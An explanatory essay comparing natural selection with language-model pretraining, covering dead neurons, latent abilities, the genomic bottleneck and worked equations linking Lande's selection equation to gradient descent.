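# Unused capacity in evolution and in neural network pretraining

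## What is being compared, and what is unused capacity?

Natural selection shaped living things over billions of years, and gradient-based training shapes the neural networks behind today's language models over weeks or months. The two processes are physically very different, but both improve a system by scoring what it does, regardless of how it does it. An organism's score is roughly how many offspring it leaves, and a language model's is how well it predicts text. A good deal inside both kinds of system is therefore not scored, including stretches of DNA without function, neurons that never switch on, and abilities that nobody asked for. "Unused capacity" refers to all of these.

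The comparison is between the forms of the two processes. In her 2023 Gradient article *Interpretability Creationism*, machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra granted that training is "not literally biological evolution". She argued that it is still useful to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by asking how each feature arose, because some features may be relics or side effects with no function.

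### Pretraining

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one neuron, or unit of the network, influences another.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage of a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large text collection. The model receives the opening of a passage, and its parameters determine a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

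Next the program works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved. Gradient descent changes every parameter a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, as computed from a batch of examples. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, a general theory of adaptive processes, writes the step as

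s → s − η∇L

where s stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Each batch is a random sample of the text, so the steps are noisy, and the full name of the method is stochastic gradient descent. For a sense of scale, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, trained models of 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100 billion tokens in batches of four million. That makes about 25,000 steps.

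Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the weight is used. Dewulf and colleagues write it as a separate term, −ηλW, which depends only on the current weight W and two constants, not on the data.

Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage of training that starts from the pretrained parameters. It uses a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The training method is much the same as in pretraining, but the scores now reward different behaviour.

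### Natural selection

In evolution, genes take the place of parameters. An organism's genotype is its full hereditary information. Development is the growth of a body under the influence of its genes and surroundings. It produces the phenotype, which is everything observable about the organism, including its behaviour. Fitness measures how well the phenotype survives and reproduces. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) reviews many ways to measure it; a common one is the expected number of surviving offspring.

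The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970, and Arthur starts from them. Individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness. When all three conditions hold, gene frequencies shift. If a share p of the population carries a variant with advantage s, the share grows in one generation by sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). With a 1% advantage, a variant carried by 10% of the population would rise to about 10.09%. New variants come from mutation, which changes DNA regardless of what the organism needs.

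The formula leaves out genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies that comes from chance in who reproduces. Drift can spread a useless variant through a whole population or eliminate a useful one. Smith and colleagues recount J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that a single new mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of becoming established, so a mutation with a 1% advantage dies out roughly 98 times in 100.

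The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals, because some breed far more than others. For example, under the textbook formula for unequal numbers of males and females, a herd of one bull and ninety-nine cows has an effective size of about four.

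Pretraining usually alters a single network, while natural selection sorts a population. The gradient also points each change in a helpful direction, which mutation does not. Several authors have tried to reconcile the two processes. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the initial variation and gradient descent as strongly directed selection among them. Arthur drops the requirement of a population and counts training as a case of what he calls cumulative selection. He concedes that the variation is not purely random and likens it to selective breeding. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed that training a network by very small random mutations is equivalent, on average, to gradient descent. Some of this may be relabelling, but comparing unused capacity requires only a single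 property that both processes plainly have.

### The score depends on outputs

Scoring puts no direct pressure on anything that makes no difference to the scored output. *The three dimensions of somatic evolution*, an article on how cancers develop, gives the biological version of this principle. Selection can act only on the phenotype, so it affects particular genes in proportion to what they contribute to the selected trait, and a gene variant that contributes little should drift. In neural network training, two sets of parameters that give the same predictions on a batch receive the same loss on that batch, even if their internal computations differ. A parameter has a gradient of zero if changing it slightly doesn't change the loss.

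*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* models the step from genotype to phenotype as possibly noisy, so the same genes can give a range of phenotypes. A neural network with fixed parameters is less noisy, since it gives nearly the same probabilities each time it reads the same text.

The word "direct" matters in the principle because parts that don't affect the score still change. Mutation and drift alter DNA that has no function, and weight decay shrinks weights that have no effect. Smith and colleagues point out that copies of a gene can also multiply by duplication within the genome, not only through the organism's reproduction, which is how selfish genetic elements can spread without benefiting their host.

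Unused capacity also takes resources to maintain. An organism has to copy and maintain all its DNA, and if doing so lowers its reproduction even slightly, the useless DNA affects its fitness. An idle neuron uses memory and electricity, but the ordinary training loss depends only on the model's predictions. Engineers can add a term to the loss that discourages resource use. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes training runs with an extra penalty that favours sparse activity. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of the neurons stayed inactive through an entire training step of about a million tokens.

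### Inert parts, latent abilities and silent differences

An inert part is a stretch of DNA, a weight or a neuron whose state makes no difference to any scored output. A well-known example in humans is the remnant of the GLO gene, which in most vertebrates encodes the enzyme for the last step in making vitamin C. Monkeys and apes also have only a remnant. *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* (Drouin, Godin and Pagé, 2011) reports that the gene stopped working about 61 million years ago and has since lost seven of its twelve exons, the segments that code for protein. The paper explains that the ability to make vitamin C is always lost through damage to this gene because losing the enzymes that act earlier in the pathway would disrupt other processes, whereas the GLO enzyme is used only to make vitamin C.

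Losing the gene did not reduce the animals' fitness because their food contained plenty of vitamin C. An individual without the gene gets scurvy on a diet that lacks the vitamin, so a part is inert only relative to the conditions in which it was scored. Drouin and colleagues consider the rival idea that losing the gene was an advantage, since making vitamin C also produces hydrogen peroxide. They reject it because some bats and birds seem to have regained a working gene, which selection should have prevented if the loss were an advantage. This evidence is suggestive but hardly decisive, because drift can spread a mildly harmful change and few cases are known.

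The neural counterpart is the dead neuron, which outputs zero on every input tested. In Meta's OPT language models, a neuron in the feedforward layers outputs exactly zero unless its weighted input is positive, and a zero output adds nothing to the network's running representation of the text. If a neuron outputs zero on every input, the weights into and out of it all have zero gradient, so the loss provides no gradient to reactivate it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through these models and found many dead neurons in the first half of the network, including more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model. They noted that some of these neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The same caveat applies to the vitamin C gene, which is known to be inert only under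 the conditions that someone has checked.

Many newer models use smoother activation functions, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and tentatively attributes this to the activation function. But Dewulf and colleagues found dead neurons in Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as dead when both its training signal and its activity fell below low thresholds. About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 neurons qualified, and almost exactly the same ones did so on web text, code and mathematics. This overlap is evidence against these neurons being specialised for particular subjects. Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and they call their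 check on outside models preliminary.

Unlike an unused part, a redundant part does work, but removing it causes no visible harm because another part can do the same work. Deleting one part at a time and checking for damage therefore cannot distinguish redundant parts from unused ones.

A latent ability is one that a system has, or can gain with little change, but that was never scored during its evolution or training. Reading is the standard human example. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so selection had no chance to adapt the brain for it. Yet almost any child can learn to read with some years of teaching and no genetic change. Ecologists call a similar pattern ecological fitting, which Arthur describes as a species establishing itself in a new habitat with the traits it happened to have on arrival.

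For a language model, the typical case is a skill that appears after brief fine-tuning. A freshly pretrained model that receives a question may well continue with more questions, as a list on a web page would. After fine-tuning on a fairly small set of questions and answers, the same model answers questions on subjects the set never mentioned, so its knowledge of those subjects must have come from pretraining. This case is less clear than reading, because a large text collection contains interviews, exam papers and forum threads, which gave the model some practice in producing answers. With a collection that size, it is hard to show that pretraining never scored a given skill.

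Whether an inactive gene is an inert part or a latent ability can depend on how many changes it would need to work again. Two bat species have GLO genes that make a working enzyme, although an older survey of 34 bat species had found no sign of its activity. Drouin and colleagues conclude that an inactive gene was reactivated, probably through a few changes in its regulatory sequences, since the coding part had stayed largely intact. The primate GLO gene is too damaged to be restored by so few changes.

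A silent difference is a difference in internal make-up between two systems that behave the same wherever they were scored. The simplest case is in the genetic code, where the DNA triplets GAA and GAG both specify the amino acid glutamate, so two animals can differ at that spot and still build the same protein. Larger differences can also cancel out. *Evolution of gene regulatory networks by means of selection* notes that many genetic variants can produce the same phenotype. In a neural network, swapping two neurons within a layer, together with all their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every prediction the same.

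Exchanging neurons doesn't change a network's output on any input. Other differences leave the output unchanged only on inputs that the training covered. Saphra and her co-authors repeatedly trained text classifiers with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a run. She reports in The Gradient that the models fell into distinct clusters, and that a model's cluster predicted how it would generalise. Two models that look interchangeable on the training data can therefore behave differently on new data.

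Treating these cases as the same leads to bad inferences. For example, the common idea that things decay when they fall out of use is true of the vitamin C gene, which has been decaying for tens of millions of years. It is not true of reading, which relies on sight, speech and memory, because selection maintained those abilities for other reasons long before there was anything to read. It does not apply to GAA and GAG, because both are in use.

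Even inert parts behave differently in genomes and networks. A broken gene decays because mutation never stops, but a dead neuron's weights stay exactly the same as long as their gradient is zero and the training run has no weight decay. With weight decay, they shrink steadily towards zero. The weights behind a latent ability are usually safer because they also contribute to predictions that the loss scores, so the gradient counteracts the decay when those predictions start to get worse.

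## Is pretraining more like evolution or like learning in one lifetime?

The weights of a trained network could correspond to an animal's genes or to the connections in its brain, many of which change with experience. If weights are like genes, a dead neuron resembles a broken gene that a species still carries, but if they are like brain connections, it resembles a nerve cell that one animal never used, which disappears when the animal dies.

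### The case for evolution

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pretraining is a "crappy evolution". He meant that both processes provide a starting point for later learning. For example, a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so trial and error can't have taught it to run.

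AI developers need a similar starting point for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training program rewards the successful ones. A network with random weights almost never succeeds, so the program has almost nothing to reward. Karpathy worked on an early OpenAI project to build agents that used web pages through a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project came far too early for this reason. Today's computer-using agents start from a pretrained language model. In a post that MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy described pretraining as "one candidate solution to the cold start problem".

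Karpathy compares pretraining to evolution in terms of the purpose it serves, but he is wary of taking the comparison further. Unlike evolution, pretraining imitates documents that people wrote, and he says the result is more like a ghost than an animal.

Jacob Buckman goes further than Karpathy in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He likens gradient descent to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. In-context learning is when a model uses the text in its input, such as a few worked examples, to do a task better while its weights stay fixed.

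Buckman argues that gradient descent is a poor match for how people learn. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Adding a skill by fine-tuning takes a large dataset, whereas a person may need only an explanation or a few examples. Fine-tuning on one skill can also ruin another (catastrophic forgetting), while human skills fade gradually. He thinks evolution is a better match on each count because it is slow, draws on the experience of countless ancestors and can lose old abilities.

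Forgetting in a neural network only loosely resembles the loss of a trait in evolution. Primates lost their vitamin C gene because they no longer needed it, whereas a network usually forgets because new training overwrites weights that the old skill still depended on.

Patel roughly measured the difference between how a model learns from training and from context. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of its open model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the size of the model's weights by the number of tokens gives about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a text, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the working data to working memory.

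The ratio exaggerates the difference. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each token it reads. The model computes the rest of the 320 kilobytes from the text and its own weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz added in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that most training tokens contain little new information, so the compression into weights is less drastic than it looks.

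The two kinds of learning may also be less distinct than Buckman's pairing suggests. Karpathy recalled experiments in which researchers trained networks to fit a straight line to points given in the context, and found computations inside the networks that resembled steps of gradient descent. He thinks language models might do something similar when they learn from context, but he doesn't claim to know.

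### The case for learning in one lifetime

Patel objected to Karpathy's comparison because human evolution has to pass its results on through about three gigabytes of DNA, which is far too little to describe every connection in a brain. A fertilised egg contains only instructions for growing a brain, whereas a model's weights are, in effect, a finished one. He concluded that evolution provides a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself.

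Karpathy agreed about the compression but replied that pretraining both stores facts and builds the internal machinery for solving problems and learning from context. He suspects that the stored facts often hinder the model, and he would like to remove many of them and keep the machinery.

Patel's claim about evolution is also too strong. Mowshowitz answered that evolution passes on a good deal of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in very few bits. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives an example in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. Other abilities are partly innate and partly learned. A young rat's brain begins to form a map of its surroundings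 the first time it explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the rat has to learn each map.

Quintin Pope (2023) raised a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He was arguing against a forecast of sudden jumps in AI capability, but his description of evolution and lifetime learning also applies here. Animals learn during their lives and lose what they learned when they die, while natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes between generations. Assuming two brain updates a second and 20 years to a generation, Pope estimated that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning steps for every generational step of evolution.

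AI developers update one network directly and keep the result. In this respect pretraining is like learning in a lifetime, because experience changes the learner itself. A process more like evolution would run billions of learning steps, delete the learner and then make one small change to the next learner's starting point.

Culture preserves some of the knowledge that would otherwise be lost when people die. Pope likens this to giving the next generation better training data. Text is a large part of culture, so a language model learns from the results of many human lifetimes. But developers can also copy a trained network's weights exactly and continue training, which has no biological equivalent because children don't inherit their parents' brains.

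Some people therefore place pretraining between evolution and lifetime learning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did so in a February 2026 interview with Patel, noting that models start from scratch and need trillions of tokens, but once trained, they adapt well within a long context. Zador had earlier argued that training has to do the work of both processes because an untrained network has no evolutionary history. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be no more or less accurate a name than "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples with known answers.

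### The genomic bottleneck

Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the mismatch between the small genome and the large brain it has to produce. A human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four kinds and can hold two bits, so the whole genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes is the size of the same sequence stored at one byte per letter.

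Zador's estimate for the brain starts from about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Naming each connection's target neuron takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without the strength of each connection.

The table compares these figures with those for two open models at 16 bits per weight, a common precision. Dewulf and colleagues found dead neurons in the newer model, Rnj-1.

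| | Bits | Multiple of the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| Rnj-1 (8.3 billion weights) | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | about 22 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion weights) | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 190 |
| List of the human brain's connections | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 600,000 |

Buckman concedes that these sizes count against his comparison, since a model's weights hold more information than human DNA can. He adds that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby. A reader commented on his essay that the working core of a model is probably much smaller and sparser than its parameter count suggests.

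In genomes too, raw size is a poor guide to how many instructions are needed. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish genome is more than 40 times the size of the human one. It therefore has more raw capacity than Rnj-1's weights, though a lungfish presumably doesn't need more instructions than a person. Human evolution evidently could have produced a longer genome, so a shortage of bits can't be the only reason genes don't list connections.

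A more important difference is how directly each process can adjust a connection. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its wiring is nearly the same from one worm to the next. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that recording whether each neuron connects to each of the others takes about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Worm genes could therefore specify each connection separately. Mammalian genes can't, so they contain wiring rules, each of which affects many connections at once. Natural selection can favour or eliminate a rule but can't adjust a single connection in a mammal's brain, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight separately.

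Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through a narrow bottleneck. They trained one network to do a task and a much smaller network to act as its genome. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the whole large network one connection at a time. In each round of training, the large network trains on the task for a few steps, the small one learns to approximate the resulting weights, and that approximation becomes the large network's starting point for the next round.

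On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, a small network with about 2,000 parameters generated the weights of a large one with about 600,000. Without further training, the large network got 94% of new digits right, compared with 10% for random weights and about 98% after full training. On a harder test with colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the small network was 92 times smaller than the large one, and the large one got 76% right at the start, compared with 89% after full training.

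These results weaken Patel's argument that a small genome can pass on only a method of learning. The generated networks could already do their task, but they learned no faster than ordinary ones and just began further along the same learning curve. However, the compression was far milder than the factor of 600,000 for a human brain, and the tasks were simple. The small network also learned directly from weights that the large one had acquired through practice. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian (offspring inherit what their parents learned) and therefore biologically unrealistic.

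On a new task, reading house numbers, the compressed version of the photograph network learned as quickly as a full copy of the trained weights, although it contained 92 times fewer values. Most of the detail in the full weights evidently made no difference to that transfer. But a genome from the digit task slowed learning on pictures of clothing, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits.

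In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary training often produced odd ways of moving, such as tumbling or sliding upside down, because these scored about as well as running. Networks that went through the bottleneck ran normally. When the experimenters increased gravity by half, these networks started badly but recovered much faster than direct copies of the ordinarily trained networks. The bottleneck seems to have filtered out odd solutions that the score alone had allowed. Pretraining has no such bottleneck, since every weight passes unchanged into the finished model.

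### Inheriting the ability to learn

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed the Lamarckian step. They treated a network's starting weights as its genes. In each generation, every network trained briefly by gradient descent and was then scored. The best three had offspring, which inherited their parents' weights from before training, with a little random noise added. What a parent learned could therefore affect how many offspring it had, but not what they inherited.

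One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and ordinary simulated evolution both produced networks that balanced it for all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, networks kept the pole up for about five steps, no better than untrained ones. But their responses to thousands of sampled positions matched those of the successful networks more often than chance.

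In another task, networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations, performance before training did not improve, but the number of passes through the data needed to master the task fell from 1,597 to 148. Midler and Pan Vazquez call this latent learning, because testing only the inherited weights would show no progress. The program did score how well the networks performed after learning, so this isn't a latent ability in the strict sense.

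The journal eLife published the paper with two reviews, which the published version does not yet address. One reviewer doubted that evolution could pass on a complete set of weights, which the genomic bottleneck rules out for large brains. The same reviewer wanted a range of tasks and a control to show how much selection contributed. The other thought the method had largely been invented before, citing a 2020 technique called ES-MAML and a much older model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. This reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on the chosen settings.

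Some of the gain in the evolved networks may come from drift rather than selection. A control run that picked parents at random would settle this, and its absence is a serious gap. In the task about plants and animals, the starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without selection, 4,000 generations of this noise would spread the weights to a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly ten times the original spread, and larger starting weights can speed up learning by themselves. Shuvaev and colleagues saw a related effect when they shuffled the weights of a generated network. Its initial performance dropped to chance, but it still learned much faster than a network with ordinary random weights.

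If the result survives that test, the two experiments together suggest that whether performance is scored before or after learning affects what a lineage inherits. Shuvaev and colleagues optimised performance before learning, which produced a head start but no faster learning. Learning did become faster, with no head start, when Midler and Pan Vazquez scored performance after learning.

Pretraining rewards both stored knowledge and learning from context, because the loss covers every token in a passage. Near the beginning, the model relies mostly on what its weights already contain. Further in, it can predict better by learning from the earlier text. This supports Karpathy's reply to Patel that pretraining produces both knowledge and a way of learning. It also means that in-context learning as such is not a latent ability of language models, since pretraining rewards it.

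### Where unused capacity would be

If weights correspond to genes, any unused capacity would be in the weights. Dead neurons would be comparable to broken genes, and weight decay to the mutations that erode them. Latent abilities would be the ones that a prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring out, as teaching brings out the ability to read in people.

If weights instead correspond to brain connections, the counterpart of the genome is whatever exists before training begins, mainly the network's design and the training program. Idle neurons would then be comparable to nerve cells that one animal happened not to use. They couldn't build up over generations, because each new brain grows afresh. This is a fair description of models trained from scratch, since a new model with random starting weights inherits no dead neurons from the one before it. The same design and training method may well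 produce new ones, though.

Artem Kaznatcheev and Konrad Kording, in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022), proposed another mapping, in which the evolving population consists of the field's algorithms, which researchers copy, modify and combine. Training a model corresponds to the development of a body, since it turns a written description into a working system. On this view, unused capacity would include components that are no longer useful but that researchers still copy from one design to the next. A search through one model's weights might miss them.

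These mappings are compatible because they describe inheritance at different levels. For most questions about unused capacity, though, a weight is most like a gene. Changes accumulate in both a population's genes and a network's weights, and copies inherit the unused parts along with the useful ones. When a developer fine-tunes a released model, the new version starts with every dead neuron of the original, much as a new species starts with the broken genes of its ancestors. Brain connections are a worse match because they disappear at death, before a long history of disuse can build up.

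The comparisons that follow therefore match weights with genes, and pretraining with a long period of natural selection. Matching weights with genes leaves out development, the process by which genes help build a body. A gene often influences many parts of the body, so a mutation that breaks one part may damage others. A weight can also affect many different predictions, but it helps compute the output that the loss measures directly, with no process of growth in between.

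## How close is a gradient step to a round of selection?

If weights are like genes, one step of gradient descent should be comparable to one generation of natural selection. For small changes, the two follow equations of the same form. The match is good for the parts of a genome or network that affect its score (fitness or loss), but much worse for the rest.

### Two equations

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how the average traits of a population change in one generation. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls it "literally gradient ascent". In slightly different letters from Grimmer's, it is

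Δm = Gβ

Here m lists the average value of each trait, such as leg length and body weight, and Δm is the change in those averages from one generation to the next. The selection gradient, β, lists how fast the logarithm of the population's mean fitness would rise with a small increase in each trait's average if the other averages stayed the same. G is a table of heritable variation, meaning differences that offspring inherit. Its diagonal holds each trait's variance, and the other entries hold the covariances between traits, which are positive when two traits tend to be high in the same individuals.

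Grimmer derives this kind of equation from the Price equation, an accounting identity in which the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between that trait and relative fitness. If relative fitness rises linearly with each trait, this covariance equals G times the slope. Selecting only for longer legs will therefore also make the animals heavier if those with genes for long legs tend to have genes for heavy bodies.

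The matching equation for training is

Δy = −ηKg

where y is the list of the network's outputs on some set of inputs, and Δy is the change in those outputs after one step. As before, η is the learning rate. For each output, g gives how fast the loss rises as that output rises. K is the kernel, a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. To calculate an entry, take each weight in turn, multiply the sensitivity of the first output to that weight by the sensitivity of the second, and add up the results. A large entry means that training on one input strongly changes the output on the other. The full name in machine learning is the neural tangent kernel.

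The training equation follows from the definition of gradient descent. A step changes each weight by −η times its gradient, which is the sum over outputs of each output's sensitivity to that weight times g. The change in the weight then changes every output in proportion to that output's sensitivity to the weight. The sensitivities therefore enter twice, and their products make up K.

G has almost the same structure as K. If the traits depend smoothly on a set of genes that vary independently, each entry of G is also a sum of products of sensitivities, but with each term multiplied by that gene's variance. If every gene has the same small variance, η, and the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness, then G equals ηK and the two equations are the same. A gradient step then changes outputs as one generation of selection would in an imaginary population where every weight varied independently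 with the same small variance.

Real populations vary more in some genes than in others, and some genes vary together. A geneticist also has to estimate G from relatives or breeding experiments, while a programmer can calculate K exactly from one network. Both equations predict only a small change, and K and G may be different afterward.

### A network with two weights

Consider a network with two inputs, x and z, and two weights:

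y = w₁x + w₂z

In every training example, x is 1, z is 0 and the correct output is 2. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, so the network outputs y = 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(2 − y)², which is 0.5 at the start.

The gradient for w₁ is −(2 − y)x = −1, and the gradient for w₂ is −(2 − y)z = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises w₁ to 1.1 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the output rises from 1 to 1.1. The kernel equation gives the same increase. The sensitivities of y to the two weights are x and z, so the kernel entry for the training input with itself is 1² + 0² = 1. Multiplying the learning rate, the kernel entry and the error gives 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1.

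For selection, the single network becomes a large population whose weights are normally distributed around the same starting values. The two weights vary independently, each with a variance of 0.04. Fitness is a bell curve of width 1 centred on the correct output, W = exp(−½(2 − y)²). Its logarithm is minus the loss, so both processes score an output the same way.

Averaging the fitness over the population gives a wider bell curve, with variance 1 + 0.04. The slope of its logarithm is the selection gradient, (2 − 1)/1.04 ≈ 0.96 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Lande's equation multiplies these by the variances of w₁ and w₂ in the population, so the mean of w₁ rises by 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 0.038 and the mean of w₂ doesn't change.

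Selection on w₁ also changes w₂ if the two weights vary together. With a covariance of 0.02, individuals with a high w₁ tend to have a high w₂. Although selection still favours only w₁, it therefore raises the mean of w₂ by 0.02 × 0.96 ≈ 0.019. When a gene spreads this way because it sits near a useful one, geneticists call it hitchhiking.

Nothing so far depends on the second input. Setting z to 1 makes w₂ affect the output. The table gives the outputs of a network with the average weights, rounded to three decimal places.

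| | w₁ | w₂ | Output with z = 0 | Output with z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| After one gradient step | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| After selection, weights independent | 1.038 | 0.5 | 1.038 | 1.538 |
| After selection, weights correlated | 1.038 | 0.519 | 1.038 | 1.558 |

The two populations have the same average output on the tested input but not on the untested one. The gap is small after one round, but it grows. If selection continued until w₁ averaged 2, and the correlation persisted, w₂ would average 1. The output with z = 1 would then be 3, compared with 2.5 for a network trained by gradient descent.

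In gradient descent, the starting weights determine the untested behaviour. If w₂ had started at −3 instead of 0.5, the loss would have been the same at every step of training, but the finished network would output −1 when z was 1. Changing w₁ never moves w₂, because plain gradient descent updates each weight only by its own gradient.

A trained network has a version of dragging that affects its outputs. The gradient step raised the output for x = 1, z = 1 from 1.5 to 1.6, although no training example had that input, because the output also depends on w₁. The kernel entry for this input and the training input is 1. For x = 0, z = 1, the entry is 0, and training on the original examples would never change the output from 0.5.

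### Selection needs variation

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, describe the direction of selection more precisely. They start with the standard equation for competing variants, in which each variant's share p of the population changes at the rate p(f − F), where f is the variant's fitness and F is the population's average fitness. They show that these changes follow the natural gradient of mean fitness, which is the direction of steepest increase when distance is measured by how much the population's statistical distribution changes rather than its parameters.

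The choice of distance matters because the ordinary gradient depends on the units. Suppose a programmer stores w₁ as u = 10w₁, so y = ux/10 + w₂z. The gradient for u is −0.1, so a step at the same learning rate raises u by 0.01 and w₁ by 0.001, a hundred times less than before. In the population, the variance of u is 4 and the selection gradient is about 0.096. The mean of u therefore rises by about 0.38, and the mean of w₁ again rises by about 0.038. Changing the units makes no difference to selection because the population's variation sets the scale.

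Grimmer calls variation the "fuel" of selection, and points out that selection can't act in a direction in which the population has no variance. Gradient descent needs only one network, because calculus gives the slope at a single point.

Selection is slow to start in a population of identical individuals. Suppose that every member starts with w₁ = 1, and that mutation adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight in each generation. The mean of w₁ doesn't move at first because the individuals don't differ. Mutation then creates a variance of 0.0001, and the mean moves by about 0.0001 in the next generation and 0.0002 in the one after. Under Grimmer's equations, the population needs nearly 50 generations to move as far as one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1.

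Selection also uses up variation. One round reduces the variance of w₁ in the independent population from 0.04 to about 0.038, while the variance of w₂ stays at 0.04. According to Otwinowski and LaMont's formula for continued selection without mutation, the mean of w₁ in this example moves a fraction t/(25 + t) of the way to its target after t rounds, or halfway after 25 rounds. In the limit, the population makes the same move as Newton's method, which uses a function's curvature as well as its slope.

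They note that the formula holds only while the population stays close to a normal distribution. Here the target is five standard deviations above the starting mean, so only about one individual in 3.5 million begins beyond it. Selection can make such individuals more common but can't create them, so a population of a thousand would soon run out of useful variants unless mutation or the mixing of genes through sex supplied new ones.

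### One score for the whole organism

At each step, gradient descent computes a separate number for every weight, which means billions of numbers for a model like Rnj-1. Selection gets only one number per organism, its count of offspring. If an individual in the example has w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.3, you can't tell from its high fitness which weight was responsible. Selection can separate their effects only because other individuals have different combinations, and over many of them a high w₁ goes with high fitness while w₂ makes no difference.

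Sex weakens this covariance by producing new combinations of genes. When two genes are on different chromosomes, their covariance halves with each generation of random mating, so the 0.02 in the example would fall to 0.01 and then 0.005. In an asexual population, offspring inherit the whole genome together, so a useless or slightly harmful gene can spread widely along with a good one. Even in a sexual population, mating can't remove the covariance between two traits when a single gene affects both.

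Mutation is an inefficient way to improve a large system. In a network with a million weights, a random change to all of them typically has only about a thousandth of its length in the direction of the gradient, and half of such changes point the wrong way. The part perpendicular to the gradient does harm only where it changes the score. Changes to w₂ do no harm while z is 0, so adding many inert weights would hardly slow the search.

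### Mutation is not like batch noise

Both processes are noisy, but the random choice of training examples is not a counterpart to mutation in inert parts.

Suppose the correct output in the example is 1.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half, and each batch contains one example. When w₁ reaches 2, its gradient is either 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the batch. This batch noise keeps moving the weight down or up by about 0.05. The gradient for w₂ is the error times z, and z is zero for both kinds of example, so w₂ is still exactly 0.5 after a million steps.

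This holds only if the gradient is zero on every example. If raising a weight helps on some examples and hurts equally on others, its average gradient is zero, but individual batches will still move it. The optimiser Adam also keeps making small changes to a weight for a few dozen steps after it becomes inert, because Adam uses a running average of recent gradients. After that, only weight decay, if there is any, changes the weight.

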